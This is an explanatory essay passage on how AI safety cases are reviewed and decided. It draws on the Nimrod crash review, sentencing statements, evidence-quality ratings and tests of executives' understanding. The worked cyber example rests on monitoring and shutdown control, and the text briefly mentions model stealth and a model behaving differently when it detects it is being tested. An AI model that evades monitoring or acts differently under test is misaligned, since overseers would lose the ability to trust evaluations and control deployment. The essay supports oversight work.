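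In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Agreeing about the level of risk doesn't settle what a company should do, because an early warning threshold is useful only if the company acts on it while the risk is still low.

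The DeepMind reviewers, by contrast, could publish everything they had, but they had seen almost nothing that was not already public. As a compromise, they suggest that a developer that withholds evidence should state that it exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers.

### Open hazards on the Nimrod

A review can also fail because nobody reads the material carefully. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after midair refueling, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a hot air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up the aircraft's safety case with the Ministry of Defence's project team, and QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

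The 2009 official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards in the Nimrod safety case "open" and more than 30% "unclassified". At a 2004 meeting to accept the work, BAE's representatives still gave the impression that they had finished. QinetiQ supported the work without having read BAE's reports. Many people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for about 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

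If someone had entered the hazards as defeaters and looked at the diagram, then under Assurance 2.0's rule for open defeaters the case could not have reached that meeting with its top-level claim apparently established.

However, that rule would not have been enough. The project team later went through the outstanding hazards and classified the fire risk from the hot duct as "tolerable". Haddon-Cave found that it plainly was not. The classification closed the doubt, so no diagram would have drawn attention to it. A later reader could have caught the mistake only by asking who had accepted the risk and on what evidence.

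### Putting the decision in writing

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that an assessment end with a sentencing statement, a short written judgement, with reasons, on whether the safety case is good enough for the decision. British engineers use "sentencing" to mean deciding what to do about a hazard, and Bloomfield and Rushby apply the word to the whole case. With a written statement, others can later question the people accountable for the decision, and a successor can see which doubts those people knew about.

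A statement for the cyber example might look like this:

| Part of the statement | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to release the system and rely on rapid shutdown to limit the damage from novel attacks |
| Judgement | The argument does not support release. |
| Main reason | We have little evidence that monitoring would detect a novel attack within a day. The log contains only attacks that it caught. |
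| Confidence | About 17% that every part of the seven-day argument holds, against a target of 95%. The inputs are rough, but no reasonable change to them would close the gap. |
| Doubts still open | Late detection; managers delaying a shutdown under commercial pressure |
| Doubts accepted | None |
| What would change the judgement | Better detection in an exercise run by outsiders, an unannounced shutdown drill, and evidence that nine days of damage would be tolerable |
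| Next review | After the exercise, or in three months if that is sooner |

The entry on confidence includes the target, because 17% means little without knowing what the decision required. It also covers how much the figure's imprecision matters. If the calculation had given 93%, the same uncertainty about the inputs could have changed the conclusion, and the entry would have to include that caveat.

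The executives might release the system anyway, perhaps because they think novel attacks are very unlikely. The statement should then give that as the reason. Otherwise, a later reader may assume the company relied on the seven-day argument and treat the release as proof that the argument was good enough.

### Two columns instead of one color

Executives rarely read a whole safety case, and many companies summarize risks for them with red, amber and green ratings. A single color combines how confident the reviewers are in a claim with how good the evidence behind that judgement is. The DeepMind reviewers avoided this confusion by specifying that their ratings described the strength of the evidence, not the probability of the claim. An executive could still easily misread "weak confirmation" as "probably false". The reviewers meant that DeepMind's tests did little to show that the model lacked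 exceptional stealth, though it may well have lacked it.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has had a similar problem for years. Under its guidance, authors should rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and separately rate how far the sources agree. When they can also estimate how probable an outcome is, they use a different set of terms.

A display for the cyber example could keep the two apart in the same way. The confidence figures below combine each subclaim with its side claim, and the ratings of the evidence are hypothetical:

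| Step | Confidence | Evidence | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within a day | 48% | Poor: a log of caught attacks | Find out how many attacks the monitoring misses |
| Revision within five days | 81% | Poor: the team's own estimate | Time the team on a realistic exercise before relying on this |
| Removal within a day | 56% | Good: many unannounced drills, with mixed results | Repair the shutdown process |

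A single scale would show detection and removal as red and revision as green. The extra column shows that detection and removal need different work. More drills would be a waste for removal, because the company already knows that its process often fails. Revision would be green even though its 81% is based on very little evidence and might drop under serious testing.

The display still relies on someone's judgement of what counts as good evidence. A company under pressure could rate its own evidence generously, so people with no stake in the release should assign the ratings and explain each one in a sentence beside it.

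### Testing whether the decision-maker understands

A signature under a sentencing statement shows that someone took responsibility, but not that they understood the case. A good safety case used to be reasonable evidence that at least its writers understood it. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, this is no longer true because there is less time for scrutiny and AI drafts more of the documents. The paper therefore proposes that decision-makers make their own understanding open to examination.

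The proposal calls for two documents. The first explains why the available understanding of the system and its safety argument is good enough for the decision. In the second, called a Personal Understanding Statement, the decision-maker claims to understand enough to decide on that basis. The statement works like a small safety case with four subclaims, covering the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision, and how the decision is framed. For example, a board that asks only whether to release a model this month has framed the decision in a way that leaves out releasing it to a few customers.

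For each of the four subjects, the decision-maker has to show five abilities: to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. Questions about the safety argument in the cyber example might include these:

| Ability | Question for the executive |
|---|---|
| Explain | Why does the seven-day claim need a side claim about delays? |
| Reason | Would a perfect shutdown drill be enough to rescue the argument? |
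| Predict | If outsiders ran an attack that stayed hidden for two weeks, which claims would lose their support? |
| Challenge | How could an attack continue after the company took the system offline? |
| Revise | What result would make you withdraw your approval? |

An executive who had read only a summary could probably answer the first question but would struggle with the second and third, which require understanding how the parts fit together. Someone needs that understanding when something unexpected happens after release and there is no time for another review.

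Nobody can understand every detail of an advanced AI system, so the proposal distinguishes direct understanding from justified reliance on someone else. For example, an executive may rely on a specialist for the statistics of a capability test, given good reason to trust that person. The statement must also list what the decision-maker doesn't understand and whether it matters. It might list how the model would behave if it detected that it was being tested, and say that this matters a great deal. A confidence figure of 90% could hide that gap from the board.

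The researchers devised tests for a fictional robotics company but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers. It is unknown whether busy executives would sit through tests of 20 combinations of subject and ability, or whether those who did well would make better decisions. Executives could also be coached to give good answers. Someone could even understand a bad argument perfectly and still approve it because of their incentives, so these tests would not replace outside review.
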